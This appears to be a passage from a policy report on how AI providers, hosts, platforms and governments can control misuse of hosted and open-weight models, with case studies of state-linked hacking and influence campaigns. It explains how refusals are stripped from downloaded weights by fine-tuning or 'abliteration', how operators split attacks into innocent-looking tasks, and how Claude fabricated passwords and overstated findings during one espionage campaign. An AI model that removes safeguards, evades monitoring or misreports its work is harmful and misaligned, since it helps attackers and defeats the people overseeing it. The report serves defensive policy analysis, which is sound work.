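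Safeguards narrow the practical gap further. CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards. A criminal who switches to it from an ordinary Claude account therefore loses a stronger model, but one that refuses part of the work. Operators lose the most by switching if they have vetted access to an unrestricted model or have learned to get past the safeguards.

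### How prevention becomes delay

If a dangerous ability appears first in a hosted model and reaches open-weight models six months later, a perfect ban keeps an operator from using it for only those six months. An operator who would have used it for two years loses a quarter of that use. If open-weight models catch up in three months, the loss is an eighth.

This can happen even if the gap does not close. AISI judged in December that the gap in hacking had stayed about the same since July, but that openly available models had become more capable. With a constant gap, providers control each new ability for a few months before openly available models match it. A shrinking gap shortens that period. In either case, the gap gives no protection against an attack that needs only last year's abilities.

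Tom Uren took this reasoning further in June 2026, when people were debating whether Anthropic should restrict its Mythos models. He argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that open-weight models had already closed the gap. The joint test of Kimi K3 a month later suggests that his conclusion was premature for advanced hacking.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, five months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that a rival's model was dangerous, but Epoch AI independently found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview was less than six months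 old when CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, so Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag implies that GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker.

The best closed models have since become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 both failed AISI's hardest cyber range, but KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two other models had solved the hardest range the institute had built by 1 December.

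A delay helps if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before criminals had anything similar, and Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. AISI also describes the delay as time to prepare. Suppose defenders need four months to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to users. With a six-month delay, they finish two months before attackers can find the flaw with an open-weight model, but with a three-month delay they finish a month too late. A provider could help as much by making defenders faster as by keeping criminals out for longer.

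### Copying hosted models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer sends a hosted model many questions and tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor that distils a provider's model without permission is using the provider's service to help build a substitute for it.

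Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: DeepSeek (more than 150,000), Moonshot (more than 3.4 million) and MiniMax (more than 13 million). Anthropic has since attributed similar campaigns to Alibaba, which used nearly 5,000 accounts, and to Zhipu.

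These figures work out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the provider can detect a campaign from its volume only by connecting the accounts. Distillation is also harder to recognise from the text than fraud or hacking, because most of the questions are ordinary ones about programming or reasoning. They are a violation because of how the developer uses the answers, which the provider cannot see.

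Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with these developers. The federal investigations cited in the House report support the general claim that Chinese developers reached American models through fraudulent accounts. How much they gained is less certain. DeepSeek's exchanges were under 1% of the total. A campaign of that size could improve particular skills but would hardly explain the company's overall success. Chinese developers also have capable researchers, so ending all unauthorised distillation would probably widen the gap but not make it permanent.

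Safeguards may limit what a competitor can copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from American models may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building attacks. Those models may have refused such work, leaving Moonshot with few examples to learn from. But Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges within months, so any such handicap did not hold back Moonshot's models in hacking generally for long.

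Developers can also respond to safeguards by copying a different model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu moved away from the better-guarded of the models it was copying. This displacement follows the same logic as displacement among criminals. Guarding the strongest model helps to the extent that copying the alternatives is less useful.

The case for control through hosted models assumes that banned users can't easily return and that they end up with a worse model if they switch to an open-weight one. Distillation makes the second assumption depend on the first. If banned developers can keep returning through resellers, they can train open-weight models on the hosted models' outputs, which improves the models that banned criminals will later switch to.

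### Sharing information between providers

An operator needs only one provider to accept them, so the least careful provider can undo the work of all the others (the weakest-provider problem). Providers already share some information, as when OpenAI's tip about users in Kenya led Anthropic to an influence operation. How much more systematic sharing would help depends on where blocked operators would go next.

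Suppose one careful provider bans 100 equally harmful operators. Thirty switch to another careful provider and keep 90% of their effectiveness, 50 switch to a laxer service or an open-weight model and keep 70%, and 20 give up. The ban removes 38% of the harm. Now suppose the careful providers share information so well that the first 30 cannot use any careful provider's models.

| What the thirty do when all the careful providers exclude them | Harm removed |
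|---|---|
| Switch to the laxer substitutes and keep 0.7 of their effectiveness | 44% |
| Give up | 65% |

Sharing adds only six percentage points if every operator can switch to another model, and 27 points if the thirty give up. If the laxer substitutes improve until operators keep 0.9 of their effectiveness on them too, sharing adds nothing unless some of the thirty give up. Sharing therefore prevents less as the capability gap narrows.

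In the DeepSeek case, the hacker reached Claude Code and Codex through the same proxy service. If OpenAI had told Anthropic about the service when it disabled the account, Anthropic could have looked for the same person among its own customers. But the proxy probably had other users, so its address alone would have been weak grounds for a ban. Details of the hacker's harness and repeated instructions would have been more reliable identifiers, and Anthropic could have checked them against its own records without seeing any other OpenAI customer's conversations.

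None of this would have stopped the autonomous attacks, which ran on DeepSeek's service. Unit 42 describes sharing its findings with OpenAI and the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, but mentions no contact with DeepSeek. Contacting DeepSeek might have been worth trying, because the attacks targeted systems in China and closing the account would have protected companies in DeepSeek's own country. An arrangement that includes only American providers misses such cases, although American companies may reasonably hesitate to send a Chinese competitor details of how they detect misuse.

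Providers also have reason to share what they learn about distillation, because a developer that loses access to Claude can copy GPT or Gemini instead. They have a stronger incentive to do so than with fraud or hacking, which usually harm strangers, because a company whose models are copied loses business. A competitor that needs millions of answers also has to leave far more traces than a lone hacker, such as large pools of accounts with shared payment details, which several providers could recognise together.

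Once an operator self-hosts a model, there is no provider to warn, but security companies and potential victims can still use a warning. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance use shared findings to update the products that protect their customers, and those updates work against the same attack whichever model the operator uses.

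## What control remains over a downloaded model

The term "open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's weights, regardless of where the model runs. An operator who uses such a model through a third-party host is still the host's customer, and the host can refuse their requests or close their account.

### What becomes of each power

The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, refuse requests, trace requests to an account, ban customers, and update or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps these powers only over the copies on its own servers.

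| Power | Open-weight model at a third-party host | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The host can read requests and answers | Only the operator can |
| Refuse | The host can add classifiers to the model's own refusals | Only the model's own refusals remain, until someone removes them |
| Ban | The host can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Update | The host can install a corrected version for all its customers | The operator decides whether to install one |
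| Withdraw | The host can stop serving the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Trace | The host has payment details and any logs it keeps | Investigators need evidence from somewhere else |

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had trained its GLM-5.3 model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training is sure to come with the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety guidelines Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release.

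*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show what a developer loses when it cannot update or withdraw a model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

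A third-party host has most of a provider's powers but is usually a weaker point of control. Any company with enough servers can offer a popular open-weight model, so an operator banned by one host can move to another and keep using the same model. Unless the hosts share their bans, the operator loses almost nothing by moving.

Tracing a self-hosted model is even harder. Researchers can sometimes recognise a model by a hidden watermark in its weights or by its statistical resemblance to a known one. This might show that a model on a seized computer was derived from GLM-5.3, but not who used it or for what.

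### Who could have acted against LAMEHUG

In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that someone posing as a ministry representative had emailed malware to government bodies. The malware, LAMEHUG, used a language model to write some of its commands. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP (*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, 2025).

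The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The Hacker News (2025) quotes CERT-UA's finding that the malware called the model through Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models and also lets customers use them over the internet. APT28 did not self-host the model. MITRE describes the same arrangement in its catalogue of attackers' software.

Alibaba had developed the model but had no part in these calls, so it could not see or stop them, whereas Hugging Face could. The security firm Cato Networks found that the attackers had used about 270 Hugging Face access keys. Disabling one key would have achieved little, but an investigator with the full list could have asked Hugging Face to disable them all at once. The malware also sent only two kinds of prewritten request, so once Hugging Face knew the wording, it could have searched for the same text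 under other accounts.

Without a lead from outside, it would have had much more difficulty, because the requests resembled routine computer administration. CERT-UA discovered the malware through reports of suspicious emails. The attackers sent those emails from a hijacked account and controlled the malware through hijacked servers, so the owners of the account or the servers could also have shut them out. A government office whose staff did not need Hugging Face could have blocked connections to it.

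Losing access to Hugging Face would probably not have stopped APT28 for long. A model of this size can run on one consumer graphics card, so the group could have set up its own server. But The Hacker News points out that traffic to a well-known service blends in with an organisation's normal traffic, and a connection to an unfamiliar server would have been easier to notice. Hugging Face could therefore have made the attack somewhat riskier and helped investigators trace it. Nobody has established how well the malware worked, and Cato thought APT28 was experimenting rather than mounting a full operation.

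### Why safeguards come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of text. The developer then trains it on far less material to refuse harmful requests. This second stage changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights. Someone who has the weights can undo the refusals with a little more training, called fine-tuning, without having to teach the model anything new.

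People who download a model can also edit its weights directly. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Removing that part made models much more willing to answer. People call these altered models "abliterated".

A model's safeguards have to be removed only once. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip them and publish the result for ordinary users to download. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as abliterated or uncensored. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the software blogger jyn (2026) describes what happened to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper version of Z.ai's model. The copy on Z.ai's service refused to explain how to build a pipe bomb. Within about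 a week of the model's release, another group had published a version that the group said refused none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

A user may not need an altered version of the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but it is plausible that Claude's safeguards are harder to bypass, because Claude has classifiers around it and a downloaded model can be run without them.

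An abliterated model can have legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". A security tester may want such a model because the original refuses some of their work. This makes it hard for a platform to decide which models to remove.

### Defences built into the weights

Filtering the training data has produced the best results so far. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so later fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to uncover. Casper and colleagues report that models built this way have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. In one project, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents. Kyle O'Brien led that project and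 is also an author of the review, but Tse and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings.

How well filtering training data works depends on the subject and the quality of the filter. Filtering has reduced models' knowledge of whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but has been less effective against narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective when they tested it for gpt-oss.

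An agent with a search tool may also be able to get around this safeguard by finding the missing information. O'Brien's team found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. Nobody has properly tested how well such a model would search for one.

Filtering out hacking knowledge may remove too much, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A model that never learned to find them could not help fix them. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open problem. It matters for agents because so much of their known misuse involves breaking into computers.

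Tamper-resistant training instead adjusts the finished model's weights, aiming to make a dangerous ability hard to restore through fine-tuning. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked these methods, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each step can use many examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600. But outsiders have repeatedly broken methods that did well in their developers' tests, and Tse and colleagues cite one attack that needed only ten unrelated examples. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

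Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Having to do that much training would deter almost nobody who already had suitable data. Obtaining the data may be harder than doing the training, but Casper and colleagues say this is unclear.

A developer can also test its own model before release by retraining it for harmful work and measuring what it can then do. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. Tse and colleagues now call these tests a necessary step, in a recommendation that Z.ai helped write. A test protects nobody if the developer publishes the weights regardless of the result. It can also understate the danger, because attackers may later have better data or tools.

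### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that releases a model in stages can still decide to withhold the weights until they are public. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at first only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then widened access before releasing the weights.

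*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Z.ai gave some defenders access two weeks before everyone else. That is long enough to test the model, but short for using it to find software flaws and getting the fixes to users.

Several proposals would make release depend on evidence about how safe a model is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) and a red zone (no release). They judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after retraining, so it reaches the red zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted model would. These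 rules are voluntary, and one company may hold back a model as too dangerous when another has already published a similar one.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) suggests publishing most of a model but reserving its most sensitive components for licensed users. In a related design, users run part of the model and the developer runs the rest. The agent would have to call the developer at every step, so the developer could still refuse. But the constant exchange between the two parts slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues say researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

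### Licence conditions and their enforcement

A developer can also publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that permits practically any use. Meta forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue violators, but only if it can find them and bring them before a court. That may influence a company like Airbnb, but it would probably do little to deter an anonymous criminal.

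The conditions on an original model also do not reliably carry over to modified versions that people publish on hosting platforms, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues. Software that infers which model a modified version came from could help a developer enforce its terms, provided the modified version is public.

Platforms can enforce their own rules. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 a month later, and that other accounts also advertised models for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had treated the models differently.

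Removing models more consistently would not recall copies already downloaded, and a skilled attacker could produce another. It would mainly hinder people who can download a model but not alter one. In comments to Stokel-Walker, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguished criminals who remove safeguards for themselves from a platform that distributes the result to everyone.

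European law leaves a gap in control over modified models. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification is significant. Removing the safeguards takes very little computing, so Gomes argues that it falls below any such threshold. Tse and colleagues describe the test more broadly, as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, removing a dangerous model's safeguards might qualify, but somebody would still have to identify the person who did it.

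### What it takes to run a leading model

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 320 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs more for the text it is processing. A server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre cards has room for both. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per card, the server costs $24 an hour. A three-hour intrusion would therefore cost only $72, while a month of continuous use would cost about $17,500.

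Buying the equipment is a bigger commitment. A consumer card such as the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so an operator would need at least six cards even with the parameters compressed to half a byte each. GLM-5.3-Flash needs less hardware, which jyn estimates would cost between $5,000 and $15,000. The operator of a $50,000 fraud could afford that, especially since they could reuse the machine for later frauds.

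Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced wrongdoers, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. That is a fair description of retraining, but anyone who can rent a server can run a model that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper quickly. Gomes cites Stanford University's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

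### Cloud companies and chip sellers

If operators need rented servers, cloud companies have some control over them. These companies know who pays, which machines the customer uses and for how long, and they can switch a machine off. But they do not normally monitor what a customer's software is doing, so a server running GLM-5.3 for an attacker looks to them much like one running it for a hotel's customer service.

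A cloud company can do more once somebody complains. If a victim records the network address behind an attack, the company can look up the customer, close the account and preserve evidence for the police, whatever model the attacker runs. But a false identity or a stolen account can defeat these measures, just as it can defeat a model provider's ban. The attacker can also hide the server's address by sending the traffic through another machine.

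Cloud companies could check the identity of everyone who rents powerful servers. But a single server with eight GPUs is enough for an attack, so the checks would have to cover many ordinary businesses. Checking only customers who rent more computing power than that would burden fewer of them, but it would apply mainly to those training models rather than running them.

A chip seller has even less control, because it normally has no connection to the chip after the sale. Gomes proposes chips that produce a signed record of the software they run, a process called attestation, and limit the computing power available to software without such a record. Governments could then allow wide distribution of weights while keeping some supervision of the machines.

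Gomes acknowledges problems with older hardware, with running such a scheme at scale, and with civil liberties. Chips already in use would lack the new controls. A record that a chip ran GLM-5.3 would not show whether the operator was testing a client's network or stealing from it. To distinguish the two, the chip would have to inspect the text and report on it, which means monitoring what people do on their own computers.

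Even with export controls, it is hard to keep chips from determined buyers. In 2025, the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for over 600 eight-chip servers, and a criminal group needs only one such server to run a downloaded model.

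Computing power is a better point of control over who trains the next leading model. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Few places can train the largest models, so governments could realistically supervise those places. Supervising training could influence which weights become public, but it would not affect weights that are already public.

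Nvidia sells the chips and has also bought Hugging Face, so it could attach conditions to both hardware and downloads. But it has little commercial reason to make it harder for people to run their own models, because it earns more when more people do.

### Stopping the agent where it acts

An agent that steals money or data has to act on a system outside its own computer, and whoever runs that system can sometimes stop the agent without knowing which model it uses.

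One proposal is for agents to identify themselves by attaching a cryptographic signature to their requests. A website could use the signature to check which company or person was responsible for an agent. If the agent misbehaved, the website could block it and would know whom to complain to. This would make an open-weight agent as accountable as a hosted one, but only if its operator cooperated. A criminal can leave off the signature or make the agent pass for a person using a browser.

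Identification is therefore most useful where a service can require it. For example, a bank could let registered agents start payments and treat all other users as people, who must confirm each payment by phone. This would not stop an attacker who enters through a software flaw, because the attacker never asks the bank for access. Strict rules could also shut out hobbyists and small firms whose agents aren't registered.

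Platforms can judge agents by their behaviour. X can look for hundreds of accounts that promote the same articles, whether Claude or a self-hosted model wrote them. Apple and Google could remove the fraudulent dating apps from their stores whichever model wrote the messages. But a platform sees only its own part of an operation, and an agent that posts slowly from a few accounts may look like an ordinary user.

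Payment services can act only against misuse that involves a payment. A fraudster with a self-hosted agent may depend on card payments as much as the sellers of counterfeit software did. But a spy can steal documents without any payment that could be blocked, and an extortionist can demand cryptocurrency instead.

The target's own defences cover the widest range of computer attacks. Fixing a flaw stops attackers from using it, whether they are Claude, GLM-5.3 or a human hacker, and defenders don't need to know who is attacking or why. This is jyn's main argument. Since anyone can now run a model capable of dangerous hacking, jyn wants companies and governments to use the best models to find and fix flaws throughout the industry, and gives them about a year to do it.

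This approach came under strain in the autumn of 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes "Black October", when many critical flaws became public within a short time. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency responders were struggling to keep up. Lambert thinks the system was working, since more people were finding and repairing flaws. That is reasonable for organisations with capable security staff, but a small clinic that installs updates twice a year would remain exposed for months after each disclosure, and publishing a fix can show attackers where to look.

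Better software does little to protect a lonely person tricked by a fake profile into sending money, or voters reading invented news. In those cases, the bank or platform is probably a better place to intervene than the victim's computer.

### Whether restricting open weights would reduce safety

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could make people less safe. Those who lose legal access would turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware or foreign providers not subject to Western rules. Governments would then know less about how people use AI. The many countries that cannot train a leading model would also depend more on a few foreign companies.

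Defenders would also lose the ability to adapt an open-weight model and run it on confidential data without sending the data to anybody. According to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026), defenders used the open model GLM-5.2 to help contain an OpenAI agent that ran on a closed model and had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In its case for GLM-5.3, Z.ai says that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools, not only the partners a closed provider selects. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest reason for openness (Newsroom America, 2026).

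Gomes points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of hosted models too. In one experiment, researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could respond by screening the examples or closing the service, which no developer can do for weights it has published.

The evidence that restriction leads people to evade it covertly is indirect. Gomes relies on chip smuggling and on a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This shows that people evade bans, but not how many would evade the restriction if a developer kept a new model's weights private. They would have to steal the weights, distil the model or use another one, each of which takes effort or gives a worse result.

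A restriction would also leave some of the benefits in place. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where someone can supervise them. This might suit a hospital or a university, but it would not satisfy researchers who need to examine a model's internal workings, or a government that does not trust the country where the servers are.

Evidence of actual harm is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. These models are not agents, but the case shows that criminals use altered weights on a large scale. For hacking, Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weak reassurance, because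 a self-hosted model leaves no records with a provider and victims can rarely tell which model attacked them. By the end of October, Lambert, who has long supported open models, was asking whether he had underestimated the risk.

The benefit of withholding a model's weights depends largely on what is already public. If equally capable weights are available, withholding another set protects almost nobody and gives defenders one fewer model to choose from. But keeping weights private does help when a model can do something dangerous that no public model can, because it delays access to that ability for everyone who can't get it another way. Tse and colleagues therefore ask for the most intensive checks on open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. They also warn that many releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody would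 have approved in a single decision.

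## What the control does against a determined state

A banned fraudster gives up when returning or switching models would cost more than the fraud is worth. An intelligence service makes the same comparison, but with much larger sums. Its campaigns do not have to make money, and it already employs people to obtain false identities and rent servers abroad. Having to spend $20,000 to get past an identity check would make many frauds unprofitable, but it is a minor expense for an intelligence service.

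A state can also wait out a loss of access more easily than a criminal can. A fraudster who loses access for three weeks loses three weeks' income, while a spy can often steal the same documents a month later. States also have legal power over their own companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would find it hard to cut off a hacker who worked for Beijing. A state can also pay for its own model or try to steal somebody else's.

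But states have weaknesses that most criminals do not. An agency has secrets to protect, and every call to an American provider sends some of them to a company subject to American law. Its staff also have to write reports for their superiors, and they tend to use whatever tool is convenient.

### Agencies, contractors and aligned groups

The term "state-linked" covers officials, contractors working for officials, and operators who merely share a state's aims or hope for its money. In its September report, Anthropic often says which kind it thinks it found and sometimes how confident it is.

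| Activity | Likely operator | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Daily briefings on Chinese dissidents abroad | A local state security bureau | Part of the Chinese state |
| Briefings that scored foreign news by political sensitivity | A contractor | Chinese government clients (medium confidence) |
| Recruiting informants close to Uyghur units in Syria's army | A contractor | Chinese state security (low confidence) |
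| A phone-interception platform in Mali | An independent consultant | Mali's state intelligence service |
| Software for a swarm of attack drones | A freelance team in Russia | Claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify |
| Attacks on about fifty organisations, run from Changsha in China | A group that included two undergraduates | Gathered material that matched state priorities |

The Changsha group may have been working for the state, practising for a career, or both. Anthropic calls its work espionage, and the group scouted foreign government networks, but it carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. One of the students was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company.

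A ban probably hurts freelancers and consultants most, because they have to find their own access to models and may have no state model to use instead. But an agency can replace a banned contractor, and using contractors makes it easier for the agency to deny involvement. Exposing a group that merely shares a government's aims may not embarrass the government.

### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

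The best-known state case is the spying campaign that received the highest risk score in the study of 832 banned accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

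People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did most of the work in between. The operators had told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and their harness gave it small tasks that each looked legitimate. This well-resourced group had designed its system to exploit the weakness of judging requests one at a time.

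The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection in mid-September 2025. The company spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, notifying victims and working with the authorities. It published the case in November.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found the campaign using, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It also found signs that the operators had given other teams their access to victims' networks. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warning helped those victims more than the ban did.

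Soon after the report appeared, some outside security researchers doubted that the attacks had been as autonomous as Anthropic said. Others objected, correctly, that the company had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that defenders could look for in their own records. The report also names no victims and does not explain how Anthropic concluded that a state was responsible. In September 2026, Anthropic did publish indicators for several cases.

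The dispute over autonomy is harder to settle because Anthropic does not define its measure. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. Those minutes included the decision to attack, so a measure based on time understates what people contributed.

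Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Some of the 80–90% must have been wasted effort. The provider's position was still valuable, because Claude did enough of the work for Anthropic to reconstruct the campaign and identify organisations to warn.

### A Russian spying campaign in 2026

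The September report describes a more damaging operation, GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They were especially interested in Ukraine's government and in companies that make military drones or their parts.

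The group used Claude at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Much of the work ran without them, and they stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. Their agents also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and altered it if so. This automation was meant to deny defenders the time they normally gain by learning to recognise a tool.

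Anthropic could see a great deal of what the group stole:

- Email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military college.
- All the mailboxes the group could export from at least two makers of drone components.
- The complete development software for a drone's vision system, which the group then spent several days taking apart.
- More than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

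The group also targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

These thefts succeeded while the group was using Claude, so the control failed to prevent them. Anthropic does not say how long the group had access before the company acted. A ban would have interrupted the automated work, since the agents needed a model for each step, but the group would have kept its harness and could have connected another model to it. The group also kept the stolen data.

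The evidence is stronger than for GTG-1002. Microsoft had independently described the group's hotel wifi attacks two months earlier, and Anthropic listed the malware by name. Neither company's account shows how much worse the group would have done without Claude.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns OpenAI found

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the Russian one, which ran a front in Latin America called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora there and hired local researchers, who apparently did honest research without knowing that Russians were behind it.

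The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the campaign in the fifth of six categories on a scale of how far such operations reach, and that it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

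The operators, however, used ChatGPT mainly for office work. In most cases OpenAI saw them writing reports to an unknown superior rather than making propaganda. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these reports revealed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A ban alone would have deprived the operators of a writing assistant. Exposure probably harmed them more, because the centre relied on researchers who did not know whom they were working for and can now find out.

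OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology, an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the Wagner Group's late founder, but it did not say with certainty who was responsible. Anthropic had linked the radio propagandist in its Central African Republic case to the same organisation. Anthropic says Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled Politology since late 2023. If both companies are right, each could see only part of the same network.

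The operators of the Iranian campaign posed as seven invented journalists and offered real publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 published or republished articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign may have run for about fifteen months before OpenAI stopped it, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI did not identify the outlets, so their readers cannot tell which articles were fake.

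Operators in both campaigns used VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not serve Russia or Iran. OpenAI observed that the campaigns closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The campaigns could therefore have continued without ChatGPT, but less conveniently.

### The argument that denial fails

Sceptics can argue that a state that wants an American model will get covert access to one, returning after a ban by the same routes criminals use. If that becomes too difficult, the state can use its own model or an open-weight one, so a provider cannot deny it a capable agent.

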